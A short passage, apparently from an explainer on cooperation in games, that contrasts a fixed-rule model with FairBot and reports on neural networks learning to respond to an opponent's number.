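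In this model the players choose their numbers, but the rule that makes them respond to each other is fixed in advance, whereas FairBot's designer chooses how it responds. Todorov and colleagues also tried letting neural networks learn the rule. Networks that started with a strong enough response to the opponent's number reached high payoffs, but those that started with no response often failed to learn one.
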